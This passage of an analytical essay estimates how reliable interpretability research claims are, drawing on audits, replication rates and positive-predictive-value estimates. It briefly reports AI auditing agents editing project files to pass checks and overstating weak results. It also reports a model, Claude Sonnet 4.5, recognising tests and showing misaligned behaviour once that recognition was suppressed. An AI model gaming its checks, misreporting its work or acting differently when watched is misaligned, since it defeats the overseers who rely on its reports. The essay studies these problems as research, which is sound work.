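| Language models plan rhymes at the line break | Narrowed | An effect in small models; the plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku is untested by outsiders |
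| The cat-and-car neuron shows superposition | Reinterpreted, provisionally | What the neuron responds to |
| Large models can detect and name injected thoughts | Narrowed | Detection, in some models |

Of the nine claims, one was true if we count only confirmed claims, and six were true if we also count the narrowed ones. Neither figure is a good estimate of the field's PPV, partly because there are so few cases.

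Famous claims may be more reliable than average. Lan and colleagues note that leading experts check their work rigorously before publishing it, while much of the other work in the field comes without this assurance. Several of these studies also used tiny networks, where researchers can test every input, or GPT-2 small, which many people know well. An explanation of a large model by a less experienced team could have errors that nobody has looked for.

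But claims also become famous because they are surprising or sweeping, and such claims can be wrong in more ways. Researchers are more likely to re-examine results they doubt or can explain another way, and a paper that contradicts a famous result will attract more attention than one that agrees with it. The permutation networks are well known largely because two groups disagreed about them. Repeated testing also gives a claim more chances to fail. If the Mary-and-John circuit had attracted less interest, perhaps nobody would have run it alone on prompts with a second Mary, and the original algorithm would look more secure.

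## What audits of papers show, and an estimate of the share that would survive

We can't judge from nine famous cases how reliable an ordinary interpretability paper is. An audit gives better evidence because it applies the same checks to a whole set of papers, whether or not anyone doubts them. Two groups published audits in 2026. One reran the code behind 30 projects, and the other examined how researchers justify causal claims.

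### Rerunning the code of 30 projects

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an automated auditor on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They gave it the code, data and written report of each project and a list of pass-or-fail checks on three subjects:

- **Coherence.** Do the conclusions match the recorded results, and did the researchers report error bars or significance tests?
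- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run and compute what the report describes, and does a fresh agent get the same results without seeing the report?
- **Generalisability.** Does the finding hold for at least one example in a new model and one in new data?

Of the 30 projects, 93.3% failed at least one check on reproducibility, 80% failed one on coherence and 10% failed one on generalisability.

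These percentages are a poor guide to published research, because AI agents wrote 20 of the projects. Ten repeated known results and ten explored open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Some of their reports were badly wrong. The agent that repeated the Mary-and-John study wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference. Another agent presented a circuit as important even though removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts.

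Human researchers wrote the other ten projects. Bai and colleagues give few separate figures for them, but most of the missing figures can be worked out from the totals. All 20 agent-written projects failed the check on error bars and significance tests, so all 20 count as coherence failures.

| At least one failure in | All 30 | Written by agents (20) | Written by humans (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
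| Coherence | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Reproducibility | 28 | 18 to 20 | 8 to 10 |
| Generalisability | 3 | 0 | 3 |

At least eight of ten human-written projects failed on reproducibility, but most of the checks concern the state of the code. Twenty-two of the 30 projects failed the check that the code runs without errors, often because of a missing package or a changed software library. One human-written project had a notebook with an unclosed bracket. Nineteen projects failed for repeating an earlier computation in their code, an item on which the human judges usually disagreed with the auditor. A missing package stops the test from running, but anyone who installs it can get the original result. Its absence has no bearing on whether an attention head does what the researchers think it does.

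Two other checks matter more. Twenty projects failed the check on whether their code correctly computes what the researchers describe, and such a mistake could create a false finding. When a fresh agent repeated the experiments, the numbers differed by more than 5% in 11 projects, but the conclusion changed in only one of them. So at most one of the ten human-written projects reached a conclusion that didn't reproduce.

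The auditor's errors could make the failure counts too high or too low. Bai and colleagues ran it three times and counted a check as failed if the project failed it in any run, which raises the counts. But the auditor tended to avoid giving bad marks, and in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. It agreed with human judges on 81% to 89% of checks, depending on the subject. The judges were three of the paper's own authors, and each project was assessed by only one of them.

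The three generalisability failures are harder to interpret. Three failures in ten look bad because the check was lenient. One successful example was enough to pass, and the auditor had up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. But Bai and colleagues attribute the failures partly to demonstration code written for a particular type of model, so this result, too, partly reflects the code.

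A project can also pass every check and still reach a wrong conclusion. The human-written projects include the code for ROME, the method for editing facts. Rerunning that code should reproduce the edits but would not expose the mistaken inference about where the model stores the fact. The ten projects are not a fair sample of the field either, because one researcher, David Bau, is an author of seven of them.

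### Validation scores in place of assumptions

Lin and Liu looked for mistakes like ROME's by checking whether ten well-known papers stated their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would single out the claimed cause. None had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed some in passing, and four didn't state any. Five papers offered a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three did so in part. The two that didn't were studies of how such scores can mislead, including Makelov and colleagues' paper on subspace patching.

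These counts suggest that readers usually have to take $\alpha$ on trust. They don't show that any claim is false, because an unstated assumption can still be true.

One person coded all ten papers, and at least one of the codes looks too harsh. Lin and Liu record Wang and colleagues' Mary-and-John paper as having no test that could have counted against its claim and no sensitivity analysis. But Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads on which their circuit did worst, which seems like the kind of test Lin and Liu want.

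Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers. Two people coded each paper from its title, abstract and publication details. They report that none of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions, but this is almost no evidence, because the coders couldn't have seen such a section from an abstract. The count of papers that substitute a validation score is 19 or 26, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements.

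The coders disagreed a lot. Cohen's kappa was 0.43 on whether a paper substitutes a score and 0.26 on whether it discloses its assumptions. When another coder repeated the work, kappa against the stricter version of the original codes was 0.25 for substitution and 0.08 for disclosure. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would be easy to recognise. The low agreement could equally mean that abstracts are too short to judge or that the coding rules are vague.

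There may be a real difference between methods. Under the stricter count, all six papers on SAEs and all three on causal abstraction substituted a score, compared with two of seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on patching illusions has made researchers in that area more careful. But the samples are tiny, and Lin and Liu chose the original ten papers to illustrate a problem, not to measure how common it is.

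### Replication projects and testimony

Neither audit tested the claims with substantial new experiments. Second Look Research was set up to do this for AI safety work, including interpretability. Lan and colleagues say it aims to produce open-source replications in one place. Its fellowship is a summer programme at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (*Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*).

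One of its published replications confirmed the original result. An earlier study of Google's Gemini models had found that a model's written reasoning mostly misrepresents how it got its answer when the task is easy. Dhoot's *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires ...* found the same pattern across 11 models from six families. This result concerns what models write, so it adds nothing to our estimate for claims about their internal parts.

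Researchers' own accounts are more pessimistic, but they should count for less than a published replication. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, zroe1 describes trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers, and says that one was mostly false and got its good-looking statistics from a very specific evaluation setup. The post doesn't name the papers, so readers can't check these claims or tell whether the papers are about interpretability. Another researcher in the thread, who often tries to run the code from AI safety papers, has noticed no particular pattern in the problems. A third warns against confusing false results with fragile ones, which are real but depend on details that the paper leaves out.

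Many failed replications may go uncounted. Lan and colleagues point out that criticisms, negative results and partial replications tend to end up in forum posts, Twitter threads and private messages, where most readers of the original paper won't see them.

### Replication rates in other sciences

Other fields have directly measured how often published findings replicate. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, Camerer and colleagues repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and Errington and colleagues repeated experiments in cancer biology. The table also includes the recent programme summarised by the Center for Open Science.

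| Field | Year | Repeated | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2015 | 100 studies | 36% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 2018 | 21 experiments | 62% |
| Cancer biology | 2021 | 97 positive effects | 40% |
| Social and behavioural science | 2026 | 164 papers | 49% |

(Replication usually means a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The cancer biologists required success on at least three of five criteria.)

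A replication rate is not a PPV, because replications make mistakes too. If replications succeed for a share $p$ of true findings and a share $a$ of false ones, the overall replication rate $s$ and the PPV are related by

$$s = \text{PPV}\cdot p + (1-\text{PPV})\cdot a \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{PPV} = \frac{s-a}{p-a}$$

The 36% replication rate in psychology implies that 38% of the original findings were true if the replications had 90% power, or 58% if they had only 60%. This assumes that a replication of a false finding has a 2.5% chance of reaching significance in the original direction.

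We should not borrow any of these figures for interpretability, because we should expect its results to replicate more often. A psychologist who repeats an experiment has to recruit new people, who may differ from the original ones, while anyone can download the same GPT-2 small. Small samples are also a big part of psychology's problem, and interpretability researchers can avoid them by generating more prompts.

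But a high replication rate would also be weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because a wrong explanation that predicts the right outputs will pass the same test again. In the permutation networks, the observations about neurons replicated even though the proposed matrix multiplication algorithm was wrong. Replications in psychology mostly test whether an effect exists, so they are more comparable to tests of whether a part affects a behaviour than to tests of a claim about an algorithm.

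### Inputs for three kinds of claim

Without a suitable sample of replications, the best we can do is estimate the share of true claims from the formula for positive predictive value. We count a claim about a part of the model as true if the part affects the behaviour when the model runs normally. A feature's label is true if the model learned the feature and the label describes it correctly. A claim that the model uses an algorithm is true if the algorithm's steps match the model's intermediate steps on the kind of prompt the claim covers.

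Each cell gives a middle value, with a range in brackets.

| | A part affects a behaviour | A feature means what its label says | A circuit carries out a stated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, $R$ | 0.22 (0.1–0.5) | 0.5 (0.25–1) | 0.1 (0.02–0.5) |
| Power | 0.6 (0.45–0.8) | 0.85 (0.7–0.95) | 0.8 (0.5–0.95) |
| False-positive rate, $\alpha$ | 0.04 (0.01–0.1) | 0.5 (0.3–0.77) | 0.15 (0.03–0.31) |
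| Bias, $u$ | 0.05 (0.01–0.2) | 0.1 (0.02–0.3) | 0.2 (0.05–0.4) |
| **PPV, middle values** | **61%** | **44%** | **21%** |
| PPV, all inputs at their worst or best | 17–95% | 19–75% | 2–86% |

The estimate's prior odds are the odds that a randomly chosen head in GPT-2 small belongs to the Mary-and-John circuit, assuming that circuit's 26 heads are the right ones. Three of the circuit's groups contain nine heads in total, and Zhang and Nanda's search with swapped names found four of them, a power of 0.44. In *CircuitKIT*'s test, the methods recovered at least 60% of the reference heads, with an $\alpha$ of about 4%. All of these numbers measure agreement with a published circuit, which is not quite the same as being right. Where the ends of the ranges don't come from these numbers, they are guesses. The estimate applies only to whole heads. Most edges don't matter, so the prior odds for a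 single edge could be as low as 0.006, which would reduce the PPV to 4%.

**Labels.** After their correction, Delisle and Tan found that between 44% and 68% of an SAE's features recurred in another run. If half of all features are real in this sense, and two thirds of the real ones have the right label, a third of all labels are true and $R$ is 0.5. The two thirds is a guess, as is the power of 0.85 used below. Heap and colleagues print 16 features for their trained network, and ten of them (63%) scored at least 0.8, which we count as a pass. With these values of $R$ and power, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives a similar pass rate, 62%. The top of the range for $\alpha$, 0.77, is the pass rate on random networks.

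The **algorithms** column has the weakest support. The lowest value for $R$ comes from the XOR network, where one of 56 formulas was correct. The middle value of 0.1 is a guess that assumes researchers know enough about the model to rule out most rival algorithms before the test. For $\alpha$, the nearest measurement comes from Geng and colleagues, who found that the worse of two circuits had the higher faithfulness in 3% to 31% of comparisons, depending on the setting. That error rate is only a rough substitute for the rate at which false algorithms pass a test. The power is also a guess.

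**Bias.** Nobody has measured $u$ in interpretability, so every value in that row is a guess. The middle value for algorithms is about what you get when an analyst can try up to five specifications. That seems plausible where researchers choose the prompts, the metric, the ablation method and what counts as a match. We use lower values for tests of one part, which involve fewer choices, and for automated scoring, which treats every label the same way.

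The estimates assume that each claim rests on one test, so a paper that runs several independent tests should do better.

If published claims were split equally between the three kinds, 42% would be true. We don't know the actual split, and it depends partly on how one reads the papers, since Joshi and colleagues found that many claims can be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. An experiment that shows a head affects a behaviour supports a claim with a PPV of around 61%, but if the paper's wording suggests an algorithm, the PPV of that stronger claim is closer to 21%.

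The ranges are so wide that the order of the three estimates is uncertain, except that a claim about an algorithm can't be more likely to be true than the claims about the parts it depends on. This is because a circuit can't carry out an algorithm unless its parts affect the behaviour.

The well-known cases offer a rough check. Three of them proposed a specific algorithm: dropping the repeated name, multiplying matrices, and adding angles on a clock. None survived in its full original form. Three failures out of three would happen about half the time if the PPV were 21% and one time in eight if it were 50%, so these cases are only slight evidence for the lower figure.

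### Which input matters most

The next table shows the effect of moving one input at a time from the worst end of its range to the best, while holding the others at their middle values.

| Input varied | PPV for parts | PPV for labels | PPV for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, $R$ | 41–78% | 28–61% | 5–57% |
| Power | 54–67% | 40–46% | 16–23% |
| False-positive rate, $\alpha$ | 48–70% | 35–54% | 16–27% |
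| Bias, $u$ | 39–73% | 41–46% | 15–30% |

The prior odds matter most in every column, partly because we know so little about them. For algorithms, the highest value of $R$ in the range is 25 times the lowest. Most of the doubt about claims of this kind goes away if researchers usually test algorithms that are already fairly plausible. But if they are picking one possibility out of dozens, hardly any of the resulting explanations will be true, even with a decent test.

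For claims about parts, bias matters nearly as much as the prior odds. The test rarely passes a useless head, so even a little selective reporting can produce more false positives than the test does. Bias makes little difference for labels, because half of the false ones pass the test anyway. Power matters least for parts and algorithms, and only slightly more than bias for labels, because missing a true explanation reduces the reliability of reported explanations much less than accepting a false one does.

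### The sample that would replace the guesses

A large enough set of replications would measure the PPV directly, without any of the four inputs. Transparent Replications, a psychology project, is an example of how to choose the papers. It selects recent papers at random from top journals, whereas earlier projects often concentrated on prominent older findings or a single journal. It has reported on its first dozen papers.

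For interpretability, the sample should come from everything that reported an explanation of a network in a given year, including workshop papers and company blog posts, where much of the field's work appears. Before testing starts, someone other than the replicators should record and classify each paper's main claim, so that nobody can quietly replace a claim about an algorithm with an easier one about a part of the network. The replicators should then write new code, use new prompts and test the claim with at least one method that the original paper didn't use.

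To estimate a PPV near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, we would need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

claims of each kind, or about 290 altogether. zroe1 thinks that a junior researcher can find out how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours. At that rate, the whole sample would take between 2,900 and 7,200 hours, or very roughly two to four years of one person's work. This is probably too optimistic, since another team in the same thread says that a single paper took them far longer. But even several times as much work would be affordable for a large AI company or a government institute.

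The replicators would need to know their own error rates. They could measure these by running the same tests on a mix of true and false explanations of networks with known mechanisms, without being told which are which. If their tests passed 80% of the true explanations and 15% of the false ones, and 40% of the published claims survived, the PPV would be 38% by the formula for replication rates.

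Replicators should also show each failure to the original researchers before counting it. For example, SAEs got poor steering results on the benchmark AxBench, but *Steering LLMs?* showed that the labels were part of the problem. Recording those results as a failed replication would have put all the blame on the SAEs.

The sample would show how many published claims are false but not why, and low prior odds ($R$) and bias ($u$) have different remedies. To separate the two, some teams would have to log every explanation they test and every analysis they run, including the ones they abandon. Replicating a random selection from those logs would give the first measurement of $R$, and comparing the logs with the published papers would give the first of $u$.

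## Which practices would raise the share, and by how much

Researchers can make their claims more reliable without waiting for a large replication project, and the formula gives a rough estimate of how much each improvement would raise the share of true claims. The table starts from the middle estimates for claims that a circuit carries out a stated algorithm, the least reliable of the three kinds of claim.

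| Change | PPV |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Lower $\alpha$ from 0.15 to 0.03 | 27% |
| Lower $u$ from 0.2 to 0.05 | 30% |
| Raise $R$ from 0.1 to 0.3 | 44% |
| Lower both $\alpha$ and $u$ | 51% |
| All three changes | 76% |

Stricter tests achieve little on their own. When $u$ is 0.2, researchers still report a fifth of the false explanations that fail the test. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.03 therefore only cuts the fraction of false explanations that they report from 32% to 22%.

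### Better ideas and earlier predictions

The easiest way to raise $R$ is to be choosier about what to test. Trott suggests looking for mechanisms that work directly on tokens, help with the model's training objective, and could extend from exact repetitions to more abstract patterns. Induction heads fit this description well. But a researcher could achieve a high PPV without learning much by testing only ideas that are almost certain in advance, such as that some head in a language model attends to the previous token.

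Researchers can test less obvious ideas without accepting low odds if they test predictions that rival explanations don't share. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of its motor cortex predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, both might hold a copy, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover during the waiting period. It took both experiments to show that either half can apparently maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

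Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, turns this approach into a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and only then generate the data that will test it.
2. **Intervene.** Change the mechanism by different amounts, with controls, and report the size of the effects.
3. **Validate.** Freeze every setting and check that the claim holds under new conditions.

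Bugaud tried the procedure on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. The proposed mechanism involved parts of the memory that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 newly trained networks, the blind predictions had an AUROC of 0.97. At a cutoff fixed beforehand, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they included 92.0% of the true cases. Interventions on the mechanism had the predicted effect in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

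Thirteen of Bugaud's 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Researchers rarely disclose this number, which helps estimate the prior odds. If 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones passed, two successes in 15 would imply that about 11% of the candidates were true, or an $R$ of about 0.125. That is close to the 0.1 in the running example, but with only 15 hypotheses, the true $R$ could easily be several times higher or close to zero.

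The full procedure needs a population of models, which limits where it can be used. Training 300 small recurrent networks is easy, but a researcher who wants to explain one large language model can't retrain it 300 times. Testing the explanation on new prompts is the nearest substitute, though it can't show whether the mechanism is an accident of one training run.

### Tests that false explanations fail

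A null baseline lowers $\alpha$ by showing researchers which results to ignore. Suppose runs on random networks lead them to adopt a stricter rule for accepting SAE labels, which lowers $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 but also halves the power. With the other inputs at their middle values, the PPV for labels rises from 44% to 56%, but the stricter rule rejects more than half of the correct labels.

Testing on held-out data screens out explanations that fit only the prompts used to find them, such as circuits picked by a search program for their high faithfulness. New prompts are easy to write, so there is little excuse for not using them. But putting new names into the same 15 templates only tests whether the circuit fits that kind of sentence. Prompts that repeat both names, like those that exposed the limits of the Mary-and-John algorithm, are a much harder test.

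A second test can raise the PPV even more if it has different weaknesses. In the running example, 80 true and 50 false explanations pass the first test. The second test also passes 80% of true explanations, independently of the first, which leaves 64. The PPV then depends on how many of the 50 false explanations the second test passes.

| False explanations that also pass the second test | True ones left | False ones left | PPV |
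|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 64 | 25 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 64 | 40 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 64 | 50 | 0.56 |

The first row assumes that the two tests make independent errors. In the last row, every false explanation that passes the first test also passes the second, so the second test removes only true explanations and the PPV falls below the 0.62 reached after the first test alone. A second test raises the PPV only if it rejects a larger share of the remaining false explanations than of the remaining true ones.

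Researchers need to know how often two tests both accept a false explanation, and they could measure this by running both on explanations they know to be false. Patching a direction and then removing it would probably do badly, since a dormant route can produce a false positive in both tests. Checking whether the model normally writes to that direction is a better second test than removing it.

### Explanations that prove something

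Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by what it helps them prove about the network. Suppose a network has to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Running it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, would establish its exact accuracy but explain nothing. If we think the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, we can check both steps in the weights by working out how much more attention larger numbers attract and whether the network correctly copies each number it attends to. This takes far less computation than running every input.

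The proof must use the worst case wherever the network departs from the explanation, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. A good explanation gives a short proof and a high guarantee. The proof's length matters as well as its guarantee, because a proof that tries every input establishes the network's exact accuracy without explaining how the network works. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to small transformers trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

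This proof method later helped settle the dispute over permutation networks, where even the better explanation gave a useful guarantee for only about half of the networks. A test with such low power could still provide strong evidence if it rarely passed false explanations. If a proof test passed half of true explanations and one in 200 false ones, a pass would raise the odds that an explanation is true from 0.1 to 10, which is a probability of 0.91.

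The proof method is hard to scale to large networks. Every real network contains small irregularities that no explanation covers, and the proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push in the wrong direction at once. In a deep network, these allowances compound until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle, and for now the method suits small networks much better than language models.

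### Fewer chances to pick the answer

Pre-registration lowers $u$ by making researchers choose their analysis before they see the results. In the running example, claims have a PPV of 0.31 when an analyst can try five specifications and report any success, assuming the attempts are independent. Fixing one specification in advance restores the PPV to 0.62.

However, anyone can download GPT-2 small and run the experiment before registering it, and a registry cannot detect this. Bugaud's rule that the test data must not exist at registration works well when researchers can train new models. For a public model, someone else could write the test prompts after registration.

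Registration also doesn't settle which analysis is right. Researchers could instead run every defensible specification and report all the results, as Mahale's acceptance rule for regulators would require. Reporting everything makes the same work far more informative. If exactly one of five independent attempts succeeds, the explanation's odds should fall by a factor of about 32, because a true explanation would usually pass more than one. Real specifications overlap, so the true factor is smaller, but the odds should still fall. A reader who hears only about the success would raise them instead. Reporting everything takes more computing time and makes the paper less tidy.

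Publishing negative results helps in the same way when the attempts come from different teams.

### Guarantees against lucky samples

Researchers also like to watch results come in and stop once the picture looks clear. This inflates false positives, just as adding participants did in the psychology simulations. Asiaee addresses it with Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), which replaces the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals $C_n$, one after each measurement, that satisfies

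$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \geq 1-\delta$$

Here $\theta$ is the true average score and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error, say 5%. There is a 95% probability that all the intervals are right, so the researcher can stop whenever they like.

The simplest version divides the 5% ($\delta$) among the measurements, giving the $n$th an allowance of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, so that the allowances add up to $\delta$. Allowing for repeated looks makes the interval wider. After 740 measurements, the confidence sequence extends about 11 percentage points either way, compared with 5 for an ordinary interval of this type.

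A second version is usually much narrower. For each possible average $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on every new score, $Y_t$, at odds that would be fair if $m$ were correct. After $n$ scores, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before the score arrives. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. So if the gambler gets there, we can rule out $m$. After 2,000 measurements on Mary-and-John circuits, this version extended about 0.5 points either way, compared with 7 for the simple one.

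CIF also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they give those results less weight in the average. This finds counterexamples faster but can slow certification. In one experiment, certifying a fidelity of at least 90% took 131 measurements instead of 64.

Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the Mary-and-John task, scoring each by how much of the model's normal preference for the right name it restored. The 13-head circuit averaged 97.2% and the 3-head circuit 96.4%, and CIF certified that both were above 95%. Both certificates may be correct, but we can't use them to determine which heads the model needs.

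The certified number also depends on the intervention. In a small image classifier, a simplified version that kept half of the neurons in one layer had a fidelity of 99% when each of those neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says that CIF deals with estimating a quantity and not with whether the quantity identifies the mechanism. Because more prompts are so easy to get, I expect stopping early to account for a small part of $u$ in this field and the choice of intervention to account for a larger part.

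The method in *Certified Circuits* protects against a lucky choice of examples. It deletes examples at random, reruns the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part enters the circuit only if the search selects it in more than a set share of runs, $\tau$. If each example has a probability $p$ of deletion, the circuit provably stays the same after any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

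additions, removals or replacements of examples. With the image settings of $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers a single change. Larger sets of examples allow much larger values, up to 59. Reusing earlier calculations keeps the cost to about 2.4 times that of an ordinary search.

For the Mary-and-John task, the stable circuit matched the accuracy of the ordinary one with 58% fewer edges, which suggests that many edges in ordinary circuits are there by accident. The image results deserve more suspicion. On a set of difficult photographs, the full classifier was right 7% of the time and the stable circuits 94%. The researchers take this as a sign that the circuits dropped misleading cues, but they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. Also, a circuit that is right where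 the model is wrong can't be a good description of what the model does with those images.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu propose a norm borrowed from economics, where researchers who claim to have found a cause have to say what must be true for their method to find it. A paper on interpretability would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether it claims a cause or only an association;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
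3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu would have Wang and colleagues list the assumptions behind activation patching for the indirect object identification circuit and test two of them: that the circuit is complete and that patching does not activate a dormant pathway.

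Writing down an assumption doesn't make it true, so the norm has no direct effect on $\alpha$. It may help indirectly by showing other researchers which assumptions to challenge. It could also lead authors to claim less. A researcher who avoids causal language to qualify for Lin and Liu's exemption has replaced a strong claim with a weaker one. An author who can't defend a claim about an algorithm might claim only that certain heads affect the behaviour. By the earlier estimates, this would raise the PPV from 21% to 61% without any new experiments.

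Lin and Liu acknowledge that economists still argue about whether each other's assumptions hold. No direct evidence yet shows that the norm makes interpretability claims more reliable, but following it adds only a page or two to a paper.

### Review that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts, partial results and criticisms that would never become a paper. Users would get credit for this work on a public profile, much as programmers do on GitHub. They would also debate proposed guidelines, such as requiring a particular sanity check, and link to the experiments that support or undercut them.

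The most useful part of the proposal may be a record of which claims depend on which others. If someone overturned an assumption, the platform would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. For example, people following studies that build on the Mary-and-John circuit would get an alert if one of its heads turned out to have a different role.

The platform would lower $u$ by making failures visible, and it would encourage people with no stake in a result to test it again. But Lan and colleagues haven't yet built the community of users it needs, and checking other people's work currently brings little prestige. They can point to LessWrong as evidence that some researchers will do it anyway.

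Lan and colleagues also suggest that AI agents could trace chains of claims and rerun code while humans check the output for invented findings. Bai and colleagues' auditor shows that this is feasible, though imperfect. Agents are probably most valuable for tedious work that researchers skip, such as running a null baseline 300 times or trying every defensible specification.

The same agents could also lower the share. At an $\alpha$ of 5%, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts to confirm a false explanation will succeed at least once 99.4% of the time. Publishing the agent's complete log would remedy this. Recording everything an agent tried is much easier than recording everything a person tried, so research by agents could have a lower $u$ than research by humans.

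### Exploration and checklists

One objection is that the field is too young for rules. Researchers don't yet know what kinds of mechanism exist, and having to register every hypothesis might keep them from stumbling on a surprising one. Lan and colleagues accept that a free-form start was good for the field, but think researchers now know enough to set some minimal standards.

Exploration lowers the PPV only when researchers report its results as established findings. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, under a notice that readers should treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. If such a result later fails, it shouldn't count as a false positive. Researchers can also explore freely on half of the prompts and keep the other half for one registered test.

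The worry that authors will learn to satisfy checklists, and that readers may then trust a paper just because it passes, is harder to dismiss. If 90% of papers with true claims pass a checklist and 85% of papers with false ones do too, passing should raise a probability of 0.62 only to 0.63. A reader who treats a pass as strong evidence would be worse off than one who had never seen the checklist. Lan and colleagues therefore want guidelines to be one consideration among many, and Lin and Liu ask reviewers to watch for boilerplate. Measuring a checklist's error rates on papers whose claims later passed or failed a replication would be better still.

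### Whether usefulness can replace truth

Some researchers prefer to test whether a tool works rather than whether an explanation is true. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from seeking a near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tasks with clear results that stand in for the real goal. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and inventing new ones only when those fail. They also suggest limiting the time spent on open-ended exploration, then checking its results on a proxy task.

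The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. It learned more by testing the prediction that, if SAE features were more interpretable, a classifier built from a few of them would do better on unfamiliar data. For the most part, the classifier did not. This test followed much the same principle as deriving a prediction before looking, so the pragmatic approach still has much in common with careful testing.

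*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that simple steering can beat more complex methods, and its main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

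Learning that the 0% was misleading was clearly useful, but how to interpret the 8% depends on what the subtraction did. If it only made the model less aware of the test, the 8% is a guide to how the model would behave elsewhere. If it also made the model less cautious, the figure is too high, and if some awareness remained, it may be too low. The intervention's success doesn't show which of these mechanisms was at work.

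Testing claims by their usefulness also produces false positives. ROME edits facts successfully without showing where the model stores them, and steering can work even when the feature is wrongly labelled. Lan and colleagues add that someone still has to define "works", since a steering method can do well on a benchmark but fail on cases the benchmark left out.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability methods compete with simpler tools that never look inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever beats those tools on the chosen measure, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their work would change the world. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the more ambitious research could succeed with time, and they aren't asking everyone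 to stop doing it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, instead of on a full account of how models work. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Another is that the company needs to explain incidents in which its models have misbehaved. The team monitors models partly with tools that translate activations into text, but it doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

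These two uses require different shares of claims to be true. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain hidden misbehaviour, and a monitor flags 90 of them along with 1,000 that contain none. Only about 8% of its alarms are correct, but it is still very useful if people can check all 1,090 flagged transcripts. It doesn't much matter whether the explanation attached to each alarm is true, because someone will look at what the model did.

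An investigator trying to explain why a model broke into a computer system can't rely on a check like that. The incident has already happened, and several explanations may fit the records equally well. If the investigator picks the wrong one, the company will retrain the model to fix a problem it didn't have, and may not discover the mistake until the next incident.
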